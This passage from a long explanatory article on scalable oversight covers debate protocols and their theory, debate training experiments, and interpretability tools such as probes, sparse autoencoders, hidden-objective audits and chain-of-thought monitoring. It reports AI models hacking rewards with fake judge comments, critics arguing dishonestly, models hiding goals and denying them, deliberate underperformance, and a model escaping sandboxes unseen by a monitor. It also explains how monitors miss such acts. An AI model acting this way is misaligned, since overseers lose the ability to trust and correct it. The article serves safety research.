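| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is prime |

The judge checks that Alice's splits add up, then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Because her total was false, each split that added up had to leave a false count in one of the halves, and Bob chose that half each time. If she had said six and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false count to pursue. For the primes up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 halvings, and the judge would still test only one number.

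*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a more practical example. One agent submits a large change to a program, and a second agent, the reviewer, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first agent traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first agent cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the change.

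### The theorem and what it assumes

To find out how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that gives a true-or-false verdict in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. If a single adviser gives H a proof to check, H can settle any question in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them. In a debate about question q, Alice can force a win if

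$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until H decides in her favour. With a polynomial number of turns, statements of this form cover PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

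Optimal play is a very strong assumption. Each debater must find the best possible statement every time, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, so he must be able to count primes as well as Alice can. The judge must also be right about the last step, and training must find the optimal strategies. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. Their central claim about real debates is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

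The debaters also need evidence they can't fake. In the paper's one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debate couldn't help a judge decide whether a hidden coin shows heads, because the debaters would have no such evidence to reveal.

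In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed part of the assumption about optimal play. Under their rules, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. But debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the program change, the author would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This extra work removes much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

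### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper, later hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with people as debaters and judges. Irving described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes's team repeatedly found ways for the dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them, until it found one it couldn't block. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right. The honest debater was sure it contained a mistake but couldn't find it, and the dishonest debater would reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

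Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. For example, let x be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which. If he guesses correctly, Alice splits that range into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again. After five rounds, the chance that he has guessed correctly every time is one in 100,000.

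The halving procedure that exposed Alice's false count now protects her, because Bob can't locate the flaw in her argument. The judge can't simply take his word that a flaw exists, since he could say the same about a correct argument. Accepting such objections would let Bob defeat any long argument, but rejecting them would let false ones win.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that amplification and other oversight methods could run into the same problem once models go beyond what people can reliably supervise. An evaluator who combines the answers to ten subquestions also can't catch a false one if no assistant can recognise it.

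### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving, Georgios Piliouras and others, changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim to examine further and declares whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count for more, her reward for that round is

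$$a\,(z - p)$$

Here p is Bob's probability for the claim, and a is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The outcome z is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, human judgement decides z. In earlier rounds, z comes from Bob's own estimates for the parts of the claim, which stops him from giving probabilities that contradict one another.

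Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor of x, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives a 0% chance that x is prime and a 90% chance that any particular range contains no factor. These estimates are consistent because he is certain that exactly one range contains a factor. If Alice picks a range and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average, and the same is true if she says it is too high. Her only other reward is for an opening answer that agrees with Bob's overall estimate, so she would have done better to admit that x isn't prime.

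Bob can win this way without being much cleverer than Alice. He only needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true ones. The proof constructs them by repeatedly letting Alice look for errors in Bob's estimates and correcting the estimates after each attempt.

An honest prover is sure to win only if she knows whether each smaller claim in her argument is true and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, an argument has stability ρ if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

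The paper's example of a stable argument concerns a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. Of 600 studies, 400 would have found it effective, and at least 100 of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument that fails if any one of ten parts fails has a ρ of 10, and a chain of 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. Many mathematical proofs have this chain structure. The protocol will reject some correct arguments of this kind because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

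But Alice needs only one stable argument. If x were prime, she could drop the argument from the ten ranges and claim instead that most of 100 runs of the fast test indicated that x is prime. That claim would hold even if a few of the runs were in doubt.

The requirement limits the protocol's usefulness more than its safety. An honest estimator can still win on average against an unstable false argument, but doing so may take a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which had used a faulty definition of stability.

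Even the corrected theorem doesn't satisfy Irving, who told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem" and that no current method can be relied on to work at scale. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Scientists and courts often weigh many separate pieces of evidence, but one wrong line can create a security hole in a program.

### Experiments with debaters and judges

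Most early experiments used questions about long stories, which the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Short debates between people without this advantage had not helped judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposing answers and quote the story as evidence. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges were also more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

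It's hard to say how much of this came from the arguments and how much from the quotations, which gave judges information they couldn't otherwise get. Later in 2024, Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On tasks where the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, debate didn't consistently do better than having the judges answer by themselves.

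Debate did beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. But consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and no opponent contradicted it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements on 100 claims about little-known science and technology, with no hidden text. One claim concerned whether safety concerns exist about mirror life, which is life built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

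| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People in groups, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but their final accuracy is only about eight points better than random guessing. The people who read debates also started ten points behind those who talked to a consultant. Guessing at random after the debate would have raised the debate readers' accuracy from 41% to 50%, so part of the gain could come from debate making people less sure of false beliefs without showing them the truth. When the second question was about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance.

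Results for AI judges were mixed, and voting among several of them didn't reliably help. When copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a minority that started with the right answer gave way more often than a minority that started with the wrong one. This pattern reversed when the group included different models.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Carro and colleagues, reports experiments in which debate helped an AI judge only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also summarises the main attempt to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability between overseer and system, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) by Joshua Engels and colleagues. They had models play four games that pit an overseer against a stronger system: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors hidden in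 code, and a war game.

Engels and colleagues gave the players ratings like those in chess, then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each supervised a somewhat stronger model. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means the stronger player is expected to score about 91%, the estimated success rate was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. All the rates fell as the gap widened. Even debate would fail about half the time at a 400-point gap, so it could not be the only safeguard.

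### Training with debate

In those experiments, debate helped a judge evaluate existing answers. Its original purpose was to train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and hard competition-style maths problems. One copy of the model solved a problem and another criticised the solution. A weaker model, kept fixed throughout, gave eight verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The comparison group had no critic. The researchers used the official answers only to measure the results.

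Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It claimed that problems were flawed, and it inserted comments written to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became steadily less accurate. The solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, as in the earlier experiments on over-optimised reward models.

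With a critic, the judge's accuracy held up much longer, and the solver kept most of what it had learned. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the official answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Preserving what the solver learned matters more than raising its best accuracy by two points, because developers can't tell when a model has peaked on a task with no answer key. They need a method that doesn't ruin the model if training goes on too long.

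However, the critic still learned to argue dishonestly. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, so it quibbled over the wording of problems. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every time by swaying the judge with very long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage.

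The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy reached about its normal peak. This is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because a prompt is much easier to override than an aim a model has learned in training and has reasons to hide.

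None of these debates lasted more than three turns, which is too short to test for the obfuscated arguments that stopped Barnes. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy decays after a few turns of argument, while people can argue for hours. He has also written that the experiments since Barnes's have been too small or too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their absence from recent results is little reassurance. The maths problems may also differ from real tasks in that a critic who finds an error can usually show it in a few lines.

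### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. They began by holding a hand low or high to show how much they disagreed on each point (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor any close to them could align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

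Irving's optimism is limited. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving says AI companies' present mix of methods could work but looks "very dicey", and that the right time to slow down is now or some time in the past. The disagreement is about what research could still achieve. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is working on several lines of theory at once and doesn't need all of them to succeed. Irving hopes AI can speed up this work, because a computer can check a proof even when people can't easily judge the research that led to it.

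The history of debate gives each of them some support. Barnes reported obfuscated arguments in 2020, and theorists have since found a protocol that defeats them under stated conditions. Irving is counting on this kind of progress. But the theorists took about five years to reach a partial answer and another year to correct it, and Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two to three years.

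Irving also disagrees with his more optimistic co-author Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. He recalls that at OpenAI, around 2018, Amodei already expected a model trained on enough good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving is much less confident of this, because all the examples of good behaviour come from systems that people can still supervise.

### A safety case built on debate

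Buhl and colleagues try to show what debate could contribute if the open problems were solved. Their research agent works in the isolated data centre described earlier, and the danger is that it sabotages research, for example by inventing results. Buhl and colleagues rest the argument for its safety on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
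3. It won't become much less honest while in use.
4. Its use can tolerate some errors.

The first claim needs more than a high win rate, because an agent could deliberately avoid a strategy in training so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the agent has tried enough strategies in training that it is not holding back a better one. Nobody can yet provide these guarantees for a large language model.

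The second claim depends on the theory of debate and on the human judgements that settle the last step of each debate. If dishonest arguments can win by obfuscation, an agent can excel at debate and still lie. Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements, along with good human input. A judge who holds a common misconception will settle the disputed step wrongly, and both debaters will learn to appeal to that misconception.

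To support the third claim, developers keep running debates about the agent's real work and training it on the results, as the low-stakes bound requires. The fourth claim covers the remaining errors, which the data centre's resets and repeated checks are meant to contain.

### Why an average guarantee doesn't cover critical decisions

The fourth claim is necessary because debate theory gives guarantees only on average. The main result for prover-estimator debate is that, under its conditions, successful training gives a prover that is right with probability above 1 − 5ε on a question drawn at random from the training distribution. Let δ be the share of questions it gets wrong and s the share that are critical. Then all one can conclude is

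$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{critical}) \le \frac{\delta}{s}$$

If ε is 0.2%, the prover is wrong at most 1% of the time. For the coding agent, one decision in 100,000 is critical, so the right-hand side of the formula is 1,000, which places no limit on the error rate. The agent could get every critical decision wrong and still keep its overall error rate well below 1%.

Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% on critical decisions would require a δ of one in ten million. ε would then be 100,000 times smaller, and the theorem's bound on the estimator's computation, which grows with 1/ε², would be ten billion times larger. Training on a distribution in which half of the questions concern critical decisions would take far less computation. A δ of 1% would then allow at most 2% of those decisions to go wrong, but this limit would apply to real decisions only if the staged ones were like them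 and the agent couldn't tell the two apart.

Developers could also hold a debate about each critical action before the agent carries it out. As with a single critic, they would first need a reliable way to identify the critical actions. The debaters' incentive to object comes from training, so if nobody rewarded or retrained them on the outcome, neither would lose anything by agreeing to a harmful action.

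*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version of debate for such cases. Each debater can question copies of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which makes it harder for the opponent to change position unnoticed. The debaters also have tools for inspecting each other's internal computations, and a debater can win by showing the judge evidence that its opponent is being deceptive. How much these tools would add depends on how well humans or AIs can interpret a model's internal computations.

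## Interpretability: looking for what evaluators and tests miss

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. It could help with both failures of oversight. If a model detected a security hole in a program it wrote, its computations should contain some trace of this, even if its answer doesn't mention the hole and an evaluator approves the program. If a model would destroy a company's backups in circumstances that no test includes, researchers might find the tendency inside the network without creating those circumstances.

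Interpretability can't correct a mistake that the model shares with its evaluators, because the model then contains no better knowledge to find. It also can't reveal a dangerous tendency that leaves no readable trace until something triggers it.

### Probes

As a language model processes text, it represents each word fragment as a long list of activations, which it recalculates at every layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

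$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To build a lie detector, researchers collect statements labelled as lies or honest, then adjust w and b until p is high for the lies and low for the honest statements. They also choose a threshold for p above which the probe raises an alarm.

Real models have thousands of activations per fragment, but two are enough for an example. Suppose training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The coding agent reports that the backups are intact, and its activations are (2, 1). The sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so p is 88%. The next day it makes the same report with activations (1, 2). Now the sum is −1 and p is 27%. With a threshold of 50%, the engineers would check only the first report, even though nobody could tell the two apart by reading them.

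Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has already calculated the activations they read. The error rate was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and a language model decided the uncertain ones, about 8% of cases.

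Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole text, so one harmful line in a long document barely changes the result. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that used the highest scores instead of the average. Their improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

### Features and unusual decisions

A probe detects only the kind of thing its trainers have labelled. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few of them at a time. If dᵢ is a pattern and fᵢ (zero or more) is how strongly it is active, training minimises

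$$\left\| x - \sum_i f_i d_i \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts in which it is most active. Suppose one feature is active mainly in texts about backups and another in texts about deletion. If both are strongly active while the coding agent says it is tidying temporary files, an engineer should look more closely. The names are only informed guesses, since a feature may also be active in texts that nobody read.

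Engineers can also use mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags decisions that a model reaches through unusual internal computation. They record the model's activations during many decisions they trust, then measure how far the activations for each new decision are from these. For a single feature with value f on the new decision, and mean μ and standard deviation σ over the trusted ones, the distance is |f − μ|/σ.

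Suppose that over 10,000 reviewed deletions, a feature for "a backup exists" averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the next deletion, the agent gives its usual explanation that a backup exists, but the feature is at 0.20, 12 standard deviations below its average. The drop alerts the engineers without requiring examples of disastrous deletions, which they lack when failures are rare. However, a harmless task of a new kind will also look unusual. And if the agent was already misleading its reviewers in many of the 10,000 deletions, misleading them again will look normal.

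### Eliciting latent knowledge

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people would believe instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people like.

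Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and alter the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its stand. People would approve of the video, but to predict it correctly, the AI must have worked out that somebody would tamper with the camera. More cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled those too, so Christiano and colleagues want to find out what the AI has already worked out.

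*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers adding a "reporter" to an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The reporter is a second output that draws on the AI's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can't label the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened. This training might produce either a *direct translator*, which converts the AI's knowledge into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the vault's video would believe.

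The translator and the simulator both answer the easy questions correctly, so the training data gives no reason to prefer the translator. Any labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 easy cases and get 50 wrong, the translator disagrees with 50 labels and the simulator with none. When somebody tampers with the camera in a way people can't detect, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

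The translator may also be harder to learn. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a thief's bag, but the AI might store what is at every point in space. The more its concepts differ from human ones, the more complicated the translation becomes, so simulating a person could be simpler than translating.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one possible remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary more without being any more honest. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. They don't show that real training produces human simulators.

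### Whether probes detect what a model believes

A probe is a very simple reporter, so experiments with probes as lie detectors give some evidence on this question. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes only on falsehoods that the transcript exposes, as when a tool reports a failed test and the model then says the test passed. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing such a falsehood, and tested whether the probes could also detect lies that no reader could recognise.

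In one test, two models with secret goals each denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. The denials looked the same, but the probe flagged 94% of the false ones and 3% of the true ones. A human simulator couldn't have told them apart, because a person who read both transcripts would believe the same thing about each.

The researchers tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five models, just over 80% for two and 63% for the last, which had been trained to do badly at maths on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model didn't believe it had the goal, and its AUROC rose to 93% once it had seen an example of its own behaviour. They may be right, but researchers who explain a missed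 lie by saying that the model believed it need independent evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues did cross-check this case with a different interpretability tool.

The probe was also not clearly better than a simpler method. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, this method had a median score of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. An earlier study that Irving co-wrote had found probes ineffective on seven of the same models, so the outcome depends heavily on how researchers build the probe.

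How well a probe works depends on the examples used to train it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists several reported failures, including one in which probes averaged 0.376 on unfamiliar material after the models had gone through reinforcement learning. In its own experiments, probes trained only on contexts without deception scored near zero when the model lied, which means they ranked almost everything backwards. A probe would do this if it had learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, which is the same as the true answer when the model is honest. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.000.

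Including deceptive examples requires someone who can recognise deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated that 0.74% of their labels were wrong, or about 1,200 transcripts, but they checked the labels against another AI's judgement, so the estimate leaves out mistakes that both made. Their labels were also unusually easy to get right, because the evidence was in the transcript. Labels for subtle security holes would come from reviewers who overlook such holes, and a probe trained on those labels could learn to miss them too.

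### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can also test interpretability by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, introduced this as an alignment audit, a systematic search for hidden aims in a model that seems well behaved. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a model with a reward model that it could exploit, and also trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

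*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that people can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but the teams examined only one model, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each examination and succeeded if any of them was right.

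| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that gives the model many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked only with the model's text. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three points on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

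One case gives some support to the hope that interpretability can reveal a tendency without the input that triggers it. Some models criticised AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator identified this tendency in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder applied to 50 general prompts showed features related to AI governance and regulation. These led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it identified the tendency in 8 of 16 attempts. With either of two text-based tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

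In a second case, the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Tools that examine the models' internals did not help find this. The investigator succeeded with a tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation, because the models invented users who worked at Anthropic.

Sometimes the investigator misread the internal evidence. In a model that cheated on coding problems by storing the expected answers, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about code. A more capable investigator might have drawn the right conclusion, so these results probably understate what the tools can do. However, models with a behaviour deliberately added in a short burst of training may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour develops gradually.

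Anthropic already uses internal evidence when it assesses new models, as in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2.

### When a search finds nothing

A clean audit is weak evidence if audits often miss things. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim. Their audit would find such an aim 58% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance is

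$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 22.2%, which would lower the chance only from 10% to 8%. Both calculations are generous, because they count an audit as successful if any of ten guesses is right, and a real developer wouldn't know which guess was right.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that shows how a probe can completely miss an aim. When its instructions said the user was a business customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied doing so. When the instructions said the user was on the free plan, it behaved normally. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free users, no more than its false-alarm rate.

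The network had the same parameters in both cases. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with each kind of user, and that the free-plan persona doesn't "believe" it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe made no mistake. But developers who tested the model only as free users would have found almost nothing. They would have needed to supply the trigger, which they can't do if they don't know what it is. This was one model, deliberately trained to be divided in this way, and nobody knows how often training does this by accident.

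### When almost every alarm is false

Monitoring a model in use avoids this difficulty, because the real trigger is present when the model acts on it. But a monitor for rare failures, like the automatic grader in the earlier example, raises mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of decisions that are bad, s the share of bad decisions that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Then

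$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

*AgentDecept* (2026) gives realistic values for s and f. It describes a probe for agents that falsify information, with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. Suppose the coding agent hides a harmful act in ten of its 1,000,000 decisions a year, and the same rates apply to each decision:

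| False-alarm rate | Real alarms per year | False alarms per year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7 | 20,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

The stricter threshold halves the number of false alarms but removes two-thirds of the real ones, so a smaller share of the remaining alarms are real. The high AUROC of 0.979 summarises performance over all thresholds, but a monitor for rare events can use only the strictest.

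The company's ten reviewers could handle the 20,000 alarms, with about 54 minutes for each, but they would find it much harder to stay alert. Each would examine about 2,000 false alarms a year and see a real one about once every 21 months. These are ideal conditions for the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

A second check can reduce the reviewers' workload, as in Google's combination of a probe and a language model. If the second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, the reviewers are left with about 205 alarms a year, of which one in 40 is real. Nearly half of the ten harmful acts would still go unnoticed. This approach works only if the two monitors make mistakes on different cases.

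### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, is a related source of evidence that needs no special tools, though it isn't the internal computation itself. If an agent writes that it will report success even though the test failed, a monitor can detect the lie before the agent tells it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, judged such monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

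Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model has to write down what matters and doesn't shape the text for its readers. Training can undermine both conditions. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning, training favours models that stop writing it, whether or not they stop acting on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that leading developers have accidentally put such pressure on the reasoning many times. Similarly, a model trained against a probe may learn to lie in ways the probe can't detect.

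In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered fairly reassuring evidence that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues were more worried about the future in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI published that May. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, they identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. They called written reasoning the most informative signal available to monitors, but said it was under significant pressure.

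AISI said in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduced the report, that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor (2026), in a post about *Loss of Oversight*, called present oversight "Not great, not terrible." But developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

By November OpenAI was less optimistic too. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that had learned to predict text better could do more without writing their reasoning down, and some changes in network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models'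 control over what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The link between better text prediction and less monitorable chains of thought is awkward because better prediction is a basic aim of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks all leading developers to publish how prediction and monitorability are related in their own models.

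AISI published its own measurements on December 2. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

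In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend across models would reverse by itself.

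Developers may be able to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The quantity they reward is mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning C. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model isn't learning to write what a monitor would approve. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In other models, it helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe answers. But reasoning can be informative about an action without revealing the motive. If an agent writes "I will now run the clean-up script" and then runs it, the reasoning makes the action perfectly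 predictable, but a reviewer still doesn't know whether the agent expects the script to destroy the backups.

### How far internal evidence can replace other evidence

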